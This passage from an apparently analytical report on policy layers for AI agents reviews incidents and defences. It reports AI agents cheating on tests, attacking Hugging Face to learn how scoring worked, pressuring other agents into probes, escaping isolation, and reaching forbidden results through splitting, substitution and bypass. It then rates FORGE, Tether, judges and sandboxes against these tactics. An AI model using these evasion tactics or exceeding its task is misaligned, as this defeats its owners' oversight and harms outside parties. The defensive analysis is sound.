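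So the supposed check discouraged the simplest form of cheating, but the agents tried to defeat the check instead of giving up. An agent may react the same way when its owner describes a gate to it, if its task is impossible and it has no way to stop. In Anthropic's Siren tests, agents mostly obeyed a list of rules about their sandbox, which suggests that this isn't the usual response when the work can be done honestly.

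Wijk and colleagues also describe how the agents probed the hidden scoring rules as a group. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. A few recruited volunteers by pressuring agents that had little budget left. Limits on probing usually depend on an agent losing something if it is caught or fails. In this group, hundreds of agents could gain information from a probe even though only one bore the loss.

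During the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside the scope of their task, but wanted to help the other agents and expected the results to be useful. Most had reached the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a random sample. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, at most 6% took part in the board.

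### Sorting the cases

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign whose operators had used Claude to attack organisations. They split the work into pieces that each looked harmless, much like the attackers in DecompBench. They did this to avoid the model's refusals, not to get past a gate on its actions.

| Case | Who supplied the forbidden goal | Did the agent know the rule? | Type |
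|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed prompt at Anthropic | A researcher, through an employee | No rule stood in the way | No effective rule |
| Upload through an approved address | An outsider, through a planted file | Unclear | Substitution |
| Project settings that ran too early | An outsider, through a shared project | The agent had no part in it | Bypass |
| Messages on public wikis | The agents, to finish research tasks | Apparently | Substitution |
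| Wikimedia's citation tool | Apparently the agents | Unclear | Attempted substitution |
| Limits in Claude's fetching tool | The agent | Apparently | Substitution |
| Data behind a token or fee | The agent | Apparently | Probably bypass |
| Commands run through a server flaw | The agent | Unclear | Probably bypass |
| Sensitive form | The agent | Unclear | No effective rule |
| Anthropic's four security tests | The test asked for an attack, and the agents chose real targets | Nobody had stated one | No effective rule |
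| AISI's security test | The test asked for an attack, and the agents chose real targets | Nobody had stated one | No effective rule |
| Attack on Hugging Face | The agents, to pass a test | Yes | Bypass, after substitution |
| 2025 espionage campaign | Human operators | The agent saw only pieces of the task | Splitting |

Some of the most alarming cases are weak evidence that agents can defeat a policy layer. In the security tests at Anthropic and AISI, the agents did great damage or tried to, but the testers had not blocked internet access or told the agents to stay offline. The wiki case caused less harm but is more relevant, because agents got the forbidden result through requests that the gate allowed.

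Only one of these cases involves splitting, and people planned it. That could mean agents rarely choose it, but the ways these cases were discovered are more likely to reveal other workarounds. AISI noticed unusual network traffic, a moderator saw thousands of strange pages, and Anthropic searched for signs of internet access. An agent that splits a forbidden purchase into two permitted ones leaves two ordinary receipts. Similarly, Anthropic notes that when an agent steals data after reading planted instructions, the log contains only a successful, authorised request, so a later review would find nothing wrong. To detect splitting, an owner would have to search the records for the forbidden result, such as a supplier whose total payments exceed the limit.

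### Disagreements about the causes

Anthropic changed its explanation of its incidents within six weeks. In July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, which is a model's tendency to behave as its developers intend. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they arguably had reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise.

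By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also at fault. It replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that read single tool results without the rest of the run were much more likely to recognise that a system was real. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of a task, and says it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

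Others put more weight on the environment. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, sees the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly as failures of containment, which established security practice already covers. The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic agrees that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw, so containment has to withstand an agent that is looking for weaknesses.

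The AISI incident seems unlikely to have been a stunt to show how powerful the new models were, though Out-Law reports that some commentators wondered whether it was. AISI is not one of the models' developers, its own security team raised the alarm, and GitHub, which hosted the software project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service.

Criticism of OpenAI has centred on how much it disclosed. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. It let Wijk and colleagues investigate in the meantime, and later published the report.

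Sources told Reuters, in a report Willison quotes, that OpenAI knew about the activity in the wiki incident for weeks without disclosing it, and that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged one. The developer who hosts six of the affected wikis said the company had not contacted him, according to the report carried by Euronext.

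Detailed disclosure helps people who write rules. An early account in Fortune (2026) described the Hugging Face attack as an attempt to steal the answers to a test. A company that relied on this account might protect only its answers. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly seeking information about how the scoring worked, so the company would also need to keep its agents from accessing the scoring program and any records that reveal how it works.

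## Tests of policy layers that track history and data

Some newer policy layers record what an agent has done and where its data came from, which the gate in the wiki incident did not do. They can then block an action that would be harmless in another context.

### Following data through a task

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a layer of this kind called FORGE. In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains a planted instruction to send the company's private data to an outside address. FORGE deals with the attack as follows:

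1. The agent reads the supplier's document. FORGE adds the result to an event graph, a record that links each message, tool call or result to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. The owner's policy labels the document untrusted.
2. The agent follows the planted instruction and reads an internal file, which the policy labels sensitive.
3. The agent tries to email an outsider. FORGE pauses the call and follows the links back to both files.
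4. The policy forbids this combination, so FORGE blocks the email and tells the agent why.

The owner writes the policy in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for querying databases. In Datalog, the statement to the left of the sign ":-" holds if everything to the right of it holds. The example needs this rule:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule denies action *a* if it sends something outside the company, untrusted material may have influenced it, and it may carry sensitive data. Another rule passes the untrusted label along:

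`Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').`

An event is tainted if it depends on a tainted event. This rule is recursive, so it covers chains of any length, and an agent can't shed the label by adding more steps. Evaluation always ends with a definite answer, which the gate must have before the action runs.

When one rule permits an action and another denies it, FORGE denies it, so nobody can cancel a prohibition by adding a permission. If no rule applies, FORGE uses the default the owner chose.

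FORGE can catch splitting when the forbidden result is a flow of data, even if the steps involve several agents. It is less suited to running totals. Palumbo and colleagues list rate limits among the rules that would benefit from a future extension, because policy authors currently have to do the bookkeeping over time themselves. Substitution still works if the owner forgets to classify a tool as a way of sending data out. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through the gate, so it doesn't cover bypass.

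The graph is conservative because it treats a language model's message as depending on everything in its conversation. Once the agent has read both files, the rule therefore blocks every later email to an outsider, including one that only changes the time of a meeting. The policy ends up stricter than the owner wanted, as Schneider's theory predicts for rules about secrecy.

The tests of this example were small. When only the prompt forbade leaks, GPT-4.1-mini sent the data in all five trials. With FORGE, no data leaked in any trial, and the agent still completed a harmless version of the task every time. Average time per task rose from 5.3 to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, depending on the policy.

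Another test used a medical research system whose agents need a supervisor's approval before they query US drug-label data. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs. With it, they asked for approval after being refused and then retried the query. They gave the right answer in all 15 runs both with and without FORGE, and the average time rose from 59 to 67 seconds with it. The test shows that the agents could recover from a refusal when they had an approved route to their goal, but not what they would do if that route were closed.

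### A rule about a copied file

FORGE requires information about what each tool does, which is much harder to determine for a shell command than for an email. *Tether* addresses this problem with an example about a company's inventory file. The agent may read the file and upload a status report to an outside site, but it must not upload the inventory.

The agent uploads the report file, overwrites it with the inventory, and uploads it again. The two upload commands are identical, but only the second breaks the rule. A gate that doesn't track earlier commands has to allow both or block both.

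Tether runs each command in a throwaway copy of the file system and holds back the command's network traffic. It traces the command's system calls and translates them into eleven basic actions, such as reading, copying and uploading. Tether applies the file changes and releases the traffic only if the policy allows these actions.

Each file has a label on a scale such as Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret. Write σ(f) for the label of file f, T for the label of what the agent has read so far, and x ⊔ y for the stricter of two labels. The main rules are then:

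- Reading f changes T to T ⊔ σ(f).
- Copying f to g gives g the label σ(f), or the label of g's folder if that is stricter.
- The agent may upload f to an outside site only if T ⊔ σ(f) is Public.

Copying the inventory makes the report Sensitive, so Tether blocks the second upload. If the agent makes several copies in a row, each copy is also labeled Sensitive. Copying doesn't show the agent the file's contents, so T stays Public and the agent can still upload an unrelated public report.

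### Typed tools and shell commands

A typed tool has separate fields for its inputs, such as the source and destination of a copy. With tools like these, an owner can also write the inventory rule in Dogwood, an Amazon policy language whose rules can refer to past events. The rule forbids uploading a file if the agent has copied the inventory into it and hasn't overwritten the file since.

If the agent has only a shell, each past event is a line of text. *Tether* shows that the Dogwood rule must then quote the copying command exactly, so an agent can get past it by substitution, using a differently worded command with the same effect. No list of commands will cover every variant. Dogwood also checks only the past 24 hours by default, so an agent that waited a day could upload the copy.

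Even with typed tools, longer chains are a problem for a language that can only match past events, because the owner has to write a pattern for each chain. With *m* kinds of copying action and up to *k* copies in a row, that takes *m* + *m*² + … + *m*ᵏ patterns. For three kinds and up to four copies, the owner has to write 120 patterns, and an agent can evade them all by making a fifth copy. A broader rule could forbid uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory, but this would also block harmless reports.

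Tether avoids the wording problem that makes rules about command text miss violations, because it monitors what a command does. It can't track how data moves inside a program, though, so it has to approximate, which causes false alarms. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the new file as if it contained the old one. Similarly, it counts a search through every file on the computer as reading all the secrets on it.

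### How well Tether worked

*Tether* replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena, in which agents do programming and system administration. Some of the agents also had a harmful side task. For comparison, the paper also put the same runs through the judge in Claude Code's auto mode, both with its standard rules and with Tether's policy added.

| Gate | Attacks blocked (of 344) | Honest runs blocked (of 1,590) |
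|---|---|---|
| Tether | 100% | 4.7% |
| Auto mode, standard rules | 91.6% | 9.7% |
| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 89.2% | 3.5% |

This comparison favours Tether because it includes only runs that Tether can trace. It leaves out runs with background processes or databases. It also leaves out attacks that consist of harmful changes to files the agent is allowed to edit, which a judge might recognise but Tether cannot.

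The perfect score excludes a large share of runs. According to *Tether*, 28% of MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22% of LinuxArena runs need a model to read their content. Another 36% and 72%, respectively, involve background processes or databases, which Tether can block outright but can't yet follow. If these are percentages of all replayable runs, the score covers about a third of MonitoringBenchHonest and 6% of LinuxArena. An owner whose agent maintains a web service can't realistically block all database access.

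The policy may also fit these benchmarks better than it would fit other tasks, because a language model repeatedly revised its 24 rules after checking earlier versions against benchmark runs. An owner with new tasks will probably see more false alarms, at least at first.

Tether blocked 74 honest runs. Fifty involved changes to protected system files that the task hadn't asked for, and seven involved contact with undeclared sites. *Tether* considers these blocks justified. The other 17 blocks came from broad searches that happened to touch secret files. Tracing slowed the experiments, but *Tether* gives no figure for the delay.

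### Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025, use information-flow control, which labels data by its origin or secrecy and restricts where it may go. Palumbo and colleagues describe CaMeL as separating control from data by planning first and acting afterwards. A planted instruction that the agent reads later can't change the existing plan. Planning first doesn't help if the plan itself splits an action to get around a policy, as when an agent decides at the start to order a desk in two parts.

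FIDES builds label checks into the agent's planner and can hide tool results from it. Its policy forbids actions with real consequences once untrusted content has entered the agent's context, and it forbids sending confidential data to unauthorised recipients.

Palumbo and colleagues ran this policy inside FORGE and compared it with one of their own. Their policy checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so it can permit an action even after the agent has read something untrusted. They used AgentDojo, the benchmark from Ray's experiment, with GPT-4o as the agent. These are the results when the system also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results:

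| Additional defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| A model picks the permitted tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with FIDES's policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| FORGE with its own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The last column leaves out attacks in which FORGE blocked every harmful call. Both FORGE policies nearly eliminated successful attacks, but FIDES's policy also stopped most of the useful work. This result may understate how much useful work FIDES allows as designed, since hiding untrusted results from the planner could let the planner do more.

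Choosing the permitted tools in advance is much simpler than either policy and let the agent complete more tasks. An owner would have to decide whether cutting successful attacks from 3.1% to 0.2% is worth losing another 11 percentage points of completed tasks. The attacks that still succeeded with FORGE involved the agent's final written answer, which didn't pass through the gate.

Runs took an average of 5.9 seconds without an additional defence, 7.7 with FORGE's own policy and 10.2 with FIDES's. In a separate test on customer-service tasks, FORGE's decisions typically took less than a millisecond each. Palumbo and colleagues attribute part of the overhead in their experiments to the extra model calls that follow a block.

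According to *Tether*, CaMeL and FIDES, like FORGE, require advance knowledge of what each tool does, so they can't give guarantees for an agent with a general shell.

### Ledgers that count approvals

Taneja and Weber instead use their gate's memory to decide when it can stop asking a person for approval. The gate sorts commands into 33 classes, such as writing tests or reading credentials, and a ledger counts how many times in a row a person has approved each class on each resource. An agent could earn the right to write documentation in one code repository without supervision, but still need approval to change the program itself. Thirteen classes, including destructive commands, always require approval.

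To choose the number of approvals, suppose a share ε of the agent's actions would be bad. The chance of *N* good ones in a row is (1 − ε)ᴺ, if the actions are independent. To rule out a failure rate of ε with 95% confidence, the owner needs

*N* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε).

Ruling out a failure rate of 5% or more takes 59 approvals in a row. Taneja and Weber's product uses ten for every class, which can't rule out a failure rate as high as 25.9%. Each rejection resets the count, so an agent that fails 5% of the time would need about 392 approvals on average to reach 59 in a row. Taneja and Weber also warn that the count measures how the agent behaves under review, and that its failure rate could be higher once the reviewer is gone.

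This kind of memory doesn't catch splitting, because it stores approvals and not the combined effect of the agent's actions. It could even make splitting easier, because the gate puts any command it doesn't recognise into a general class of shell commands, and past approvals can allow that class to run unsupervised. Nobody would then review the ordinary-looking pieces of a dangerous operation.

Taneja and Weber tested the gate by having Claude Sonnet 5 install add-ons whose documentation included a forbidden kind of action. The agent attempted such an action in 23 of 53 cases, and the gate stopped all 23. This is weaker evidence than it appears because the measurement scripts took each command's class from the gate's own output. A dangerous command that the gate failed to recognise would probably not have been counted.

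In one of the 23 cases, the gate held an ordinary installation command for review, and the agent then substituted a command to install the same software from a different source. The gate classified the new command as running code from the internet and blocked it.

The gate added a median of 67.6 milliseconds to each tool call and interrupted the agent 3.2 times per add-on. About 85% of these interruptions concerned general shell commands. Letting those run unsupervised would cut interruptions to 0.5 per add-on, but the owner would then accept the risk from unrecognised commands.

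### Fixed checks that improve the work

Blocking usually prevents an agent from completing some tasks, but it can also save tasks that a forbidden action would have ruined. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studies an airline's customer-service agent in the τ²-bench benchmark. The agent's instructions contain the airline's rules, but its tools will carry out any well-formed request. If the agent cancels a booking that the rules protect, the tool reports success and the database is wrong. With GPT-4o-mini, 78% of the observed failures were silent in this way.

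The researchers added four fixed checks that read the database before a change. One of them blocks a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken make the booking eligible. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many trials produced almost the same gain. With GPT-5.2, the share rose from 61.2% to 71.6%.

Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the GPT-5.2 experiment, but FORGE's tests on the same airline tasks support its result. In those tests, GPT-5.2 improved from 63.0% to 77.5%, though Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

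Neither group found much benefit in the benchmark's retail tasks. FORGE raised average success from 86.3% to 87.4%, while success fell slightly in a small test by Reddy and colleagues. The retail tools already reject many forbidden requests, so a gate in front of them mostly repeats their checks.

The individual checks varied widely in accuracy. Over all the test runs, the cancellation check blocked 161 requests, all correctly, while a baggage check was right in only two of 42 cases. Some agents also failed to recover from a block. In one task, GPT-4o-mini kept triggering the same check and failed all five trials.

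The checks resist false stories. In one task, a user gives false information to get a cancellation. The agent succeeded in all 16 runs with the cancellation check, while the other versions each succeeded in at most one of 16. The check reads the booking and ignores what the user claims about it.

These checks catch splitting only if the earlier steps leave a trace in the database and the rule uses that trace. They catch substitution only for the tools they cover. Someone also has to translate each rule into code, which isn't possible for rules that depend on human judgement.

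### Approval by people and by models

The simplest way to apply rules that need judgement is to ask a person. Claude Code originally asked its user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic reported a figure of 97% in August 2026.

A high acceptance rate may be reasonable, because most of the commands were probably safe. But the study with paid testers suggests that attention fades, since they caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions also started with permission checks switched off, so for these users the alternative to a judge is often no review.

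The judge in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and the tool results so that neither the agent's arguments nor planted instructions can lead the judge to approve an action. A fast first check errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first flagged.

In Anthropic's tests, the judge blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It caught about 83% of 52 over-eager actions, in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

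A judge can catch substitutions that nobody wrote a rule for. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do.

The judge also has some protection against splitting, because it reads earlier tool calls as well as the current one. If an agent writes a program and then runs it, the judge is supposed to consider what the program does. The judge also reviews any task the agent hands to a second agent, because the second agent's record would show that task as a request from the user, even if the first agent had invented it.

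In Claude Code's auto mode, changes to files inside the project folder skip the judge because users can review and undo them. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test with 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked. Many of the risky changes were made through file edits, which shows a gap in the judge's coverage. The 81% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because the account is secondhand and the cases were unusually hard.

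Another outside test provides little evidence about the judge, because the models resisted nearly all of the attacks on their own. The firm Trajectory Labs used planted instructions to attack recent Claude models. None of its 720 attempts in auto mode succeeded, and only 0.09% of attempts without auto mode did.

### Limits on what the agent can reach

People and judges both miss things, but an agent can't leak a password that was never on its computer. Anthropic therefore recommends limiting the agent's environment first, with sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing traffic, and using judges for the risks that remain.

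These limits can also reduce the need for approval. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files and write inside its project, but blocks network access by default. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%, because the agent doesn't need to ask before taking actions that can't do much harm.

Limiting what an agent can reach is the main defence against bypass. It also removes many substitutes for a blocked action at once. For example, an agent without a network connection can't send a file out with any tool. But data can still leak through whatever access remains, as it did through Claude Cowork's approved address.

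Isolation also causes practical problems. Companies found that their security software couldn't monitor what Claude Cowork was doing inside its virtual machine. In the original design, the whole product also became unusable when the virtual machine failed, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside.

Limiting what an agent can access won't stop it from misusing the access it needs for its job. An agent that buys office furniture has to be able to place orders, and a sandbox can't distinguish two legitimate orders from a single desk purchase split into two. Telling them apart requires a gate that keeps a record of earlier orders.

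### What each design covers

| Design | Splitting | Substitution | Bypass | What the owner supplies | Test against an adapting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORGE | Yes, for recorded data flows | Only through tools the rules classify | Assumes it away | Labels for data and recipients, Datalog rules | No, fixed attacks |
| Tether | Yes, for data moving between files | Yes, for effects it can trace | Blocks some untraceable routes | Labels for files and sites, lists of protected files | Yes |
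| CaMeL and FIDES | For data moving between typed tools | Only through tools with known effects | Assume it away | Labels for data, rules for each tool | Fixed attacks on FIDES's policy |
| Approval ledger | No | Partly, by grouping similar commands | No | Acceptable failure rates | No |
| Fixed checks | Only if earlier steps show in the database | Only for the tools they cover | No | Code for each rule | No |
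| Approval by people | If they remember earlier steps | If they notice | No | Nothing in advance | No |
| Auto mode's judge | Partly | Often | No | Trusted locations, any extra rules | Only a few replays |
| Limits on reach | No, within the permitted area | By removing whole routes | Yes | Lists of permitted files and sites | In Siren, with deliberate gaps |

Tether's test comes closest to showing how an agent might study the policy layer and change its approach. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash received ten tasks with instructions to get past Tether and either leak a protected file or change a protected part of the system. It had up to 15 rounds per task, and could keep trying within a round until Tether had refused it 20 times. *Tether*'s security analysis assumes that an attacker knows the whole policy, but its description of this test doesn't mention whether the agent could read the rules.

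The agent's success rate against the first version was 40%. It succeeded because the tracing missed some of the ways a program can handle files, not because of faults in the rules that *Tether* had proved correct. After two rounds of repairs, the success rate was zero. A second model discarded any action outside Tether's scope before the action ran, so this result doesn't cover background processes or databases.

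FORGE and the fixed checks haven't been tested with this kind of search. Their low rates of attack and error were measured with agents that weren't trying to defeat them, and Tether's first version would probably also have looked sound if nobody had attacked it.
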